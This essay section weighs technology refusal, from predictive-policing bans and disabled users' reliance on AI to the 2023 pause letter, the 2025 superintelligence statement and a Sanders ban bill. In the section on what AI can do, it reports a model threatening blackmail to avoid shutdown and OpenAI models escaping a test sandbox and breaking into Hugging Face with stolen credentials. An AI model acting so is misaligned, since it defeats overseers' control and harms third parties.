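Some abolitionists have begun to ask whether they could use AI themselves. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model tool they are designing for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, in which people who caused harm and people who suffered it meet to repair it without punishment. The team interviewed nine practitioners, held a "dreaming session" that six of them attended, and used what they heard to write criteria for judging a model's answers. The criteria include whether an answer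 avoids words such as "punishment" and "shame", accounts for unequal power between the people involved, and identifies when the police or a university office would make matters worse. The team plans to choose the simplest and most accessible model that satisfies the practitioners.

The paper reports no model tests yet, so it shows how to choose a tool but not whether one helps. It is also in tension with da Hora's position, because a tool for describing a conflict to a computer turns that conflict into data. The tension is smaller if practitioners choose the tool and can stop using it, since people in a police database have neither option.

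### What makes a ban hold

The bans that failed or weakened mostly did so because of gaps that careful drafting can close. San Francisco police could borrow a neighbouring force's facial recognition, so a ban has to cover results as well as purchases. The Santa Cruz ordinance makes it unlawful to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, and staff who receive a result they did not request must record and publish it.

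A ban should also define a technology by what it does, because companies rebrand their products. Santa Cruz's definition covers any software used to predict where crime will happen or who will commit it, so it would apply to PredPol under its new name, Geolitica. But the definition also covers software for finding trends in past crime, which might include ordinary crime maps and spreadsheets, and officials may be tempted to ignore a rule that broad.

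Someone outside the police needs the power to enforce the ban. In Santa Cruz, any resident injured by a violation can sue to make the city comply and delete the data. The city first gets 90 days to correct the violation, and the ordinance doesn't provide for damages, so a department risks little by breaking the rule once. Residents also have to learn of a violation before they can sue, which is difficult when an officer has phoned a colleague in the next town.

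A ban binds only the city that passes it, and the council can loosen even a well-drafted one. New Orleans loosened its rules when residents were frightened of violent crime, and a council that bans a tool without paying for anything else has little to offer them at such a time. Even people who want to keep the police therefore have a practical reason to take the abolitionists' second demand seriously. Plainfield's mentoring scheme or Newark's rebuilt lots would give residents something to lose if the money went back to software.

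## Does refusal abandon people who would benefit?

League City's residents voted before giving up whatever help the licence-plate cameras gave their police. Critics of refusal worry about people who get no say. Suppose a professor with good eyesight never uses chatbots and persuades her university to ban them. She loses little, but a blind student who relied on one to get through badly made websites loses a lot. On this view, refusers tend to have good alternatives, and their refusal hurts people who don't. Zong and Matias's question about cost covers only what refusers themselves give up, so it would miss the student.

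### The privilege objection

Disabled writers have made this objection. Disability Debrief, a news site, quotes an essay called *Ableism and ChatGPT*, whose author wonders why so many educators oppose a tool that could make education more accessible, and suspects it is partly because ChatGPT "threatens to disrupt able-bodied privilege". In *AI, Binary Thinking, and Disability*, a blogger who has been ill for 30 years writes that nobody has the right to "gate-keep the tools disabled people use". The blogger is angry with AI companies over jobs, copyright and the environment, but thinks the anger has turned into all-or-nothing thinking that makes life harder for people who need AI.

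The objection is at least as strong in countries with few professionals. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. The paper is not about refusal, but its figures are relevant because a patient who turns down an AI system in Nairobi may have nobody better to ask, while a patient in London can see a doctor.

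Research on non-use helps to separate the people involved. *Addicts without Substance?* (2020), a study of Facebook users under a government ban, sets out a scheme that Wyatt proposed in 2003:

| | Chose not to use it | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | Excluded |
| Used it before | Rejecters | Expelled |

The professor is a resister. If the university adopts her ban, the blind student joins the expelled. According to *Methods for Generating Typologies of Non/use* (2020), much of the earliest research treated non-use as a digital divide, and later researchers paid more attention to people who decline. Confusing refusers with excluded people does harm either way. *Transient Non-Use* holds that deliberate non-use is "not a deficit", so a programme to get refusers online would misunderstand them, while calling excluded people refusers would excuse whoever shut them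 out. The same person can be both. The older immigrants in *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* went without some services because the designers had not provided for Korean speakers. They deliberately passed over others in favour of information that people in their community had checked.

### What blind people stand to lose

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud while they navigate by keyboard. In recordings made for the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), eight blind and low-vision people took 2.28 times as long as eight sighted people on computer tasks.

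AI can narrow this gap. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, tested AskEase, an assistant that follows what is on the screen and gives instructions suited to a keyboard. Twelve screen-reader users tried unfamiliar tasks both with AskEase and with their usual tools. They completed more tasks with AskEase and reported less effort and frustration, though this was a small study by the tool's makers. Because the usual tools included other AI assistants, much of the gain may have come from designing for screen readers. Someone who refused only the badly designed assistants would lose less than someone who refused them all.

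Another use is describing pictures for blind and low-vision people. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 of them an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over two weeks, the participants photographed whatever they needed to identify, including medicines and food labels. The descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the group's earlier study of an older kind of app. But when participants asked questions about a photo, 22.2% of the answers were wrong. Some answers gave the wrong dose of a medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, and a person who can't see the label has no easy way to notice. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even so, a blind person who gave up such an app would lose a useful tool that is sometimes dangerous.

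*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,070 disabled AI users and 665 other AI users. Of the disabled users, 44% had used AI to describe images, compared with 26% of the others. Because the survey included only people who use AI, it can't show how many disabled people avoid it altogether.

### Clinics and classrooms short of professionals

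Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where a language model reads clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

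Agweyu and colleagues then ran a stricter test at the same company's clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the tool made patients better, though officers with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often.

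The model cost four cents per patient. If the researchers' central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, each prevented failure cost about $8 in model fees. A clinic that refused the tool may have given up a very cheap benefit or almost nothing. Officers also limited the benefit because they often did not fully follow the tool's advice. In 1,000 cases where the tool raised its most serious alert, experts judged about 92% of its advice wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 195.

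The evidence from schools is more favourable. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Researchers chose half of the 48 mathematics classes at random to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks, with a teacher in charge and two students to a device. Those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English after six weeks of after-school tutoring with Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria, though the extra lesson time may account for part of the gain.

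In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of earlier attainment, which implies that a student who began one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. The weakest students would therefore have lost little if Gemini had been refused. Google also compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, not with spending the same money on teachers, which a refuser might propose instead. But a district short of qualified teachers may not be able to hire them quickly at any price.

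### How lay people judge going without

In *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 295 people in the United States each picked a task that AI might change drastically, then described and rated the harms and benefits of developing AI for that task and of never doing so. Afterward, 83% said that someone should develop the AI they had considered.

About a third of participants thought going without would limit human potential, for instance by wasting people's time. About a quarter expected people to lose information or help, such as translation for immigrants, and 17% saw no harm. Many also saw advantages in going without, and 43% mentioned people learning more skills, depending less on technology or turning to each other more.

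Participants' ratings of the harm of going without the AI were the strongest predictor of their verdicts, with a coefficient of 0.27. The coefficient was 0.16 for the benefits of developing the AI and −0.20 for the benefits of going without it. The coefficients for the harms of developing it, through misuse and through poor performance, were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The difference between 0.27 and 0.16 could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.07. It is also unclear whether the ratings influenced the verdicts. More than half of the people who opposed their chosen use also thought AI of that general kind should not exist, so they may have rated the harms to match an opinion they already held.

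Still, the result suggests that a list of a tool's dangers will persuade fewer people than a good account of life without it. Two participants had chosen AI-assisted transport and agreed that some people would find it harder to get around without it. One supported the technology because those people would otherwise miss out on independence, while the other opposed it because human workers would keep their jobs without it.

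In a follow-up survey for *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI, including as a telemarketer and as a primary school teacher. Those who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule, for example that some work needs human empathy, than to weigh costs and benefits, so evidence of forgone benefits may not change their minds. Acceptance was lower among participants who were not men and among those familiar with AI ethics, so the people who reject these uses are not simply the most privileged.

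### What refusers can answer

One answer is that promised benefits often don't arrive. The trial in Kenya gives this some support, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) notes that giving students computers and internet access has not consistently raised achievement. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an AI agent that operates the computer for them. Over three weeks the agent, running on GPT-5, carried out 52.5% of their commands successfully. Poor results are a good reason to reject a particular product, but only until the product improves. Even an agent that carries out half of its commands may be very useful to someone who would otherwise have to wait for a sighted helper.

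Another answer is that the people who would supposedly benefit are often refusers themselves. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026) argue from disability justice in their zine *Disability, Technoethics, and Power* that the supposed benefits of generative AI are not helping anyone, disabled or not. This is hard to reconcile with the studies of blind users. Their stronger complaint is that companies decide what to build with little involvement from the communities they say they serve. *Cripping AI* (2026) cites the autistic scholar J. Logan Smilges, who wanted "less access".

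Many disabled people use AI but refuse it for certain tasks or on certain terms. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026) describe how the five members of their laboratory at the University of Michigan use AI. They accept it for scheduling and busywork, especially when illness or inaccessible software takes up their time, but won't use it for writing that should be in their own voice. A blind professor, whom they call Jay, would like Google's Gemini to sort through his files but has not connected it, because Google's controls are "all or nothing" and his email contains students' data.

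Refusing in this way need not mean losing much. Contractor and Reyes let some of 211 American undergraduates use AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. A week later, without AI, those students scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test than students who had not been allowed to use it. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a student could refuse to have AI write for them and keep most of the benefit.

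Inclusion can also do harm. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which an AI system for ranking CVs marked applicants down for credentials related to disability. Such a system harms even applicants who have never used a chatbot. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, 42% of job seekers had faced an automated test or interview, and disabled applicants more often had difficulties, such as having to switch off software they relied on. When a blind participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) asked ChatGPT about blind people, the answer included myths that their other senses are stronger.

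The harder dispute is over whether AI help makes other people feel less obliged to accommodate disabled people. Chen and colleagues describe earlier software that promised to repair inaccessible websites automatically. It often clashed with screen readers, and critics said it made companies feel less responsible for fixing their sites. Jay uses AI to write emails partly out of anger at "accessibility barriers that shouldn't exist". The chronically ill blogger accepts that people could in theory learn to accommodate disability, but after 30 years is convinced they won't. If the blogger is right, rejecting the tool to keep up the pressure for reform makes disabled people wait for reform that won't come. Abolitionists face the same difficulty when they oppose correcting a faulty police score.

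### Refusing for oneself and for others

This objection barely applies to people who refuse only for themselves. Jay's decision about his email takes nothing from anyone else, and neither does the professor's decision to write without a chatbot. An engineer who won't build a reading app is a harder case, because blind people may go without it if nobody else builds it. That is a good reason for her to reconsider, but her refusal leaves everyone else free to build the app.

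A refusal on behalf of a group can also be justified if the group has agreed to it. The disability researcher Maitreya Shah, interviewed in Pondering AI's *Confronting Ableism with Maitreya Shah*, wants disabled people to "decide what technologies we want". Madan and colleagues wrote their laboratory's guidelines together after interviewing one another, and kept Jay from interviewing anyone because he had power over the others. Groups rarely agree completely, and members who disagree can lose a tool they want, as with Māori speakers who would like Whisper to understand them. A group with a real mandate from its members can reduce that loss by allowing exceptions, as when a laboratory that avoids writing with AI lets a member do so during a flare-up of pain.

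The objection defeats most refusals that people make for others without asking them. The professor had no standing to decide for the blind student, and campaigners in a rich country would have no standing to decide for Penda's clinics, whose earlier study Kenya's health ministry had approved. The campaigners could publish evidence that the tool doesn't work and leave the decision to the clinics and the patients.

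Refusing without the users' consent is easier to defend when the tool harms people other than its users. Glasses that named every passer-by would help a blind woman recognise her friends, but would also identify strangers who had not agreed to be identified. Jay already keeps photographs of privacy-minded acquaintances out of the app that describes pictures to him. A city would not need blind residents' permission to ban the glasses, since they would affect everyone on the street. It should still ask blind residents what they would lose, and whether a version that recognised only people who had agreed to it would be enough.

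## How did critical computing scholars and AI pause advocates answer each other?

A pause in frontier AI would be a refusal on behalf of everyone, including people who are looking forward to the next model. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, several of the best-known researchers who had spent years documenting the harms of language models objected, though they might seem natural supporters. The two sides have been arguing ever since.

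### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to step in if the labs would not stop. It asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and risk losing control of civilisation, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions (reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 31,000 people signed, according to FLI's *FLI Open Letters*.

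The first work FLI cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper credited to Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They compared a language model to a parrot because it strings together likely words without regard to meaning. They warned that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text and mislead people with fluent writing. They also asked whether language models could be too big, so FLI had some reason to expect their sympathy.

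Instead, the four replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they meant:

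- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the information people depend on.
- Power gathers in a few hands, which makes inequality worse.

The four agreed with some of FLI's requests, such as marking synthetic media. They objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought frightened people, advertised the products and made machines seem responsible for what companies do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They wanted regulators to require transparency and prevent exploitative labour practices. They also denied that the race towards larger models was inevitable, arguing that people had chosen it for profit.

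In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell described overlooking the harm AI already does as "a privilege" that not everyone has. Her charge was that the pause advocates could overlook it because AI was not yet hurting them. Refusers often face a similar charge. Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

### How pause advocates replied

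The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power among the harms AI already caused, and said these and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It noted that it had supported the EU's AI Act. On Mitchell's question, it suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation. That rule is workable, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. FLI also believed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

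FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that when you cite someone, you claim only that they endorse that particular sentence. That defense did little to answer Bender, who had already pointed out that the sentence concerned "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", whereas her paper was about language models and did not discuss such systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

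The critics had a stronger point that FLI's reply did not answer. FLI said that a pause would not affect products already on the market. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres complained that FLI had ignored harm companies had already done, and cited the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT. A six-month pause on larger models would not have helped those contractors. This is a good reason to want labour rules as well as a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would be wrong.

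Some people worked across the divide that year. Gebru, J. Nathan Matias, who studies data refusal, and David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, all signed a statement on AI harms from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and then cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones. In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three American policies to deal with both kinds of harm.

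### From a pause to a ban

The labs kept training larger models, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially every intellectual task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures.

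Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the text, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder. His reading is generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but its two conditions do make the ban temporary in principle.

The change of approach also suited some people who feared advanced AI but had disliked the 2023 letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that he had refused to sign the letter because he found it deeply flawed, but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warned about future AI, including people who had never wanted a pause in 2023.

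Bender discussed the new statement with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, in the podcast episode *Drag It All To Hell* (Bender and Hanna, 2025). She guessed that FLI's people were "feeling a little bit neglected by the media", and read out both conditions but did not argue against either. The statement was one of more than two dozen items in an hour-long show, so her comments were hardly a considered reply.

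In March 2026 a wider coalition issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website shows the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. FLI, the campaign group PauseAI, the consumer group Public Citizen, and conservative bodies such as the Institute for Family Studies also endorsed it. In its summary, FLI warned of companies replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The DAIR statement had made much the same complaint about power three years earlier.

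DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, three of the best-known research groups critical of the AI industry, are not among the 42. They may have declined, or nobody may have asked them. The AI Now Institute's different strategy may be part of the reason. It wants campaigners to make AI a fight about power instead of progress, and to start from the ways AI already affects people's most urgent material needs.

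In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of labour unions, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. Bender and Hanna (2026) reviewed the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, and all three were dismayed. Hanna said that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides and spent most of his time on imagined catastrophes.

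On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, the bill would define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

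Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### What AI can do

In 2023 Bender agreed with FLI that the labs were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. The DAIR statement described systems with "human-competitive intelligence" as imagined. Whether a model has a mind is still a philosophical question, but its ability to compete with people at skilled work is easier to test, and the evidence on that has changed considerably since 2023.

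At Sanders's panel, Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research. Hanna rejected this and asked for the evidence. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software faults, had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Hanna said that such tests are a poor guide to real work, and Bender said that the answers might have been in the training data. Those are fair objections to a test score, but they don't explain why the companies rely on these models themselves, and AI does now write most of the code at the leading labs.

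Tegmark had told the panel about an AI that threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Bender replied that Anthropic had set up interactive fiction and its model had continued the story. She was right that the executive was invented, but in July Fortune (2026) reported on a case with a real victim. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and found an unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter.

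A pause could be justified if the next models could do serious damage that their makers did not intend, even if superintelligence is, as Bender says, "never gonna happen". The break-in isn't evidence that superintelligence is near, but it makes the objection that pause advocates are worried about something imaginary much weaker than it was in 2023.

DAIR's point about responsibility has held up better. OpenAI built the models and ran the test, so OpenAI is accountable for the break-in. Maréchal made a similar argument about the panel, saying that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made decisions, while Sanders's guests attributed all the agency to a future machine. This is a good criticism of some of their language, such as Krueger's comparison of superintelligence to an alien species. It's less damaging to the policy, because the bill would regulate companies and imprison people.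 If builders are accountable for what they build, a law can also require them not to build something they can't control.

### Which harms count, and whom a pause would help

FLI and the DAIR authors named many of the same present harms, so they disagreed mainly about where attention should go. The critics feared that talk of extinction would crowd out the harms people already suffer. Sanders's record in 2026 is some evidence against that. In June he proposed a public wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Maréchal herself praised a press conference he held with leaders of nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and car workers' unions. The unions that endorsed the Declaration evidently saw no need to choose between campaigns. But Hanna's complaint was about how Sanders spent his time, and nobody can say how far the labour proposals would have got if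 he had spent all of it on them.

The critics also suspected that a pause would serve the people asking for it. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter, and his foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. Tegmark called it "hilarious" to think the letter was Musk's way of slowing a competitor, and said Musk had no part in drafting it. Musk now runs his own AI developer, xAI, so suspecting his motives was reasonable. But a signer's selfish motives don't make a policy bad, and the 2023 proposal would have applied to every lab.

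Some critics also worried that warnings of godlike machines help to sell ordinary software. This criticism fits some company announcements, but it doesn't fit a bill with prison sentences well, because a company gains nothing from a law that could shut down its main line of work.

FLI's guess that the labs would welcome a pause was partly right. After a letter in July 2026 on a possible AI slowdown, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of its signers "don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives urged the UN to act on AI in September, on the day Sanders unveiled his bill. Trump has resisted the executives' calls for oversight. Maréchal warned progressives against assuming that anyone who opposes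 the industry's political allies is a friend. She noted that effective altruists, whose movement includes many people worried about extinction, were spending heavily on congressional primaries. Progressives should ask where that money comes from, as they would with a corporate donation, but they can't learn from its source whether a frontier model is dangerous.

### Who should decide

In 2023 FLI said technology leaders should not decide the future of AI, but asked those same leaders to stop voluntarily. The DAIR authors wanted regulation from the start and would not "adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals". Pause advocates have since moved closer to this position. The 2025 statement made public support a condition for lifting the ban, and the Sanders-Casar bill would give the decision to elected lawmakers and a federal department.

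Public opinion seems to favour restraint, though advocates sometimes overstate it. A poll that supporters circulated with the 2025 statement found that 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. At Sanders's panel, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and Hanna asked, "what polling?" Tegmark may have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count people with no opinion as opponents. The 64% is the better figure, but it measures support for a condition on development, so lawmakers can't infer from it how many people would accept a pause in the models they use now.

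A national law would still leave out developers abroad. Sanders wants an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender objected that in those treaties governments made promises about their own actions, while an AI treaty would have them promise to control private companies. But governments have made such promises before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to ban anyone on their territory from making chemical weapons, and inspectors visit private chemical plants. A better reason to doubt an AI treaty is that it would probably be harder to verify.

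Bender is a committed refuser herself, and she would leave much of the decision about using AI to the people who encounter it at work or as patients. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. She argued that each refusal makes the next one easier, both for the person refusing and for others. She also wanted refusers to say what they value, such as accountability, human connection and credit for artists. In April 2026, in the newsletter she runs with Hanna, she and the journalist Decca Muldowney advised patients not to let doctors record them for automatic note-taking. Patients can follow that advice at their next appointment without waiting for Congress, but refusing a recording does not limit what OpenAI may train next.

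## Do the reasons for not building apply to a frontier model?

A patient who won't let software record her appointment knows that the doctor will take notes by hand instead. Baumer and Silberman wrote three questions for choices like hers, asking whether a low-tech alternative would work, whether the technology would do harm, and whether it would solve the actual problem. Answering them requires describing the situation in which the technology will be used, which is easy for most products with one purpose but very hard for the next general model.

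### A companion for a ten-year-old

Suppose a company plans to sell an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, to ten-year-olds who are home alone from three until six with nobody to talk to.

Low-tech approaches include an after-school club, a football team or a daily call with a cousin. A school can find out which are available nearby and what they cost, then ask the children after a term whether they are still lonely. A child on a remote farm may have none of these, so the answer could be different for her, but her parents and teachers would know that.

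The evidence on harm is incomplete, but people can collect more of it. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, worked with a Stanford laboratory and concluded that AI companions can worsen addiction and self-harm and that children should avoid them. The group tested leading chatbots through accounts set up as teenagers', and anyone can run that kind of test before a launch. A supplementary report on chatbots from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services is more cautious, and describes a correlation with emotional and relational harms and a lack of independent safety testing of commercial chatbots.

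ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that a ban would deprive young people of legitimate uses and require companies to check everyone's age, and that such rules often cover general chatbots too. It prefers better parental controls. But those controls depend on parents knowing what their children use, and in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told the US Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots while only 37% of their parents knew. ITIF's objections are fairly strong for a 16-year-old who wants to rehearse a difficult conversation, but weaker for a ten-year-old.

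A companion might still not address loneliness itself. It can supply conversation at any hour, but the child lacks friends, who get bored, quarrel and make up. Baumer and Silberman made a similar point about a proposal to let coffee drinkers send comments to the people who grew their beans. Postcards could do that too, and neither postcards nor the new system would settle whether drinking coffee from the other side of the world every day is sustainable. A company that counts minutes of conversation might also record a success when a child stops looking for other people to talk to.

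Given these answers, the company should not sell the companion to ten-year-olds unless it can produce much better evidence. Others have set similar limits. In 2025 Character.AI, a large companion platform, announced a ban on users under 18. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, records that New York in 2026 banned companions for minors on social media platforms, and that both houses of its legislature passed a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys. People who disagree about the age limit can still agree on what evidence would justify changing it.

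### The next general model

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train a model more capable than any it has. Customers might use it to write cover letters, plan lessons, read medicine labels aloud or search software for security flaws. Some of these uses have a low-tech equivalent. People can write their own cover letters, and a sighted neighbour, if at home, can read a medicine label aloud. Other uses have no such equivalent, as in 2026, when AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove by hand for decades.

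A refuser can reply that a proof can wait, or that existing models already produce such proofs. The second reply is more useful because it rests on the right comparison, between the next model and the current one. But nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do, so neither side can say what the world would miss without it.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors put a version of the low-tech question to their whole field in 2021. Bender repeats it in *ChatGP-why* (2023), a set of lecture slides, asking whether ever larger language models are "inevitable or necessary" and, if people don't need them, what they need instead. She also borrows a term from Gebru and Torres, "unscoped technology", for systems that companies sell as good for everything. Such a system can't be tested against its intended use because it has no particular one. On this view, having no answer to the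 low-tech question is itself a reason not to build.

That is a good argument against selling one model for every purpose based on a few tests. It fails as an argument against building anything general, because it would also have counted against the computer. Buyers can test a general tool one use at a time, as Penda Health did in its Nairobi clinics.

The harm question is harder still. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect that if companies build superintelligence soon, people will by default lose control of it, which would probably mean human extinction. They also fear misuse by terrorists, war between great powers, and a regime that holds power permanently. They compare four courses of action and rate the risk of losing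 control as "low" only for an internationally coordinated halt, and as "high" for today's light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements. They also acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt, which would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and might have to last decades.

A rough calculation shows how much the decision depends on the probability of losing control. Suppose that training the model now instead of ten years later would save a million lives through better medicine, and that losing control would kill all eight billion people. If only expected deaths count, the risk outweighs the benefit once its probability exceeds one in 8,000. Barnett and Scher think the danger is far greater than that, while Bender says that superintelligence is never going to happen, so the calculation favors waiting on their view and training now on hers. A trial season could supply the probability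 needed to judge Baumer and Silberman's garden sensors, but it can't supply this one, and neither does the break-in at Hugging Face.

Whether the model solves the real problem depends on the use. With a computer-checked proof, a mathematician can know that a theorem is true, but she may also want to understand why. Trotta (2025), in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*, argues for restraint in research because he thinks the aim of academia is to advance knowledge for humans. His article *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan's expectation that AI agents will eventually write the papers and other agents will read and summarise them. Science would then keep producing results, but people would understand fewer of them.

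The three questions therefore have different answers for the proof, the letter and the label. They can guide a decision about any one of these uses, but together they don't settle whether to train the model.

### Four assumptions

Most cases in the refusal tradition involve a clearly defined community. Santa Cruz's council could ban predictive policing because the police and the residents they watched were all in Santa Cruz. An illustrator in Lyon whose drawings a developer copied and a blind man in Nairobi who needs his medicine labels read both have a stake in the next frontier model, but no council represents them both, and they might vote differently on whether to build it.

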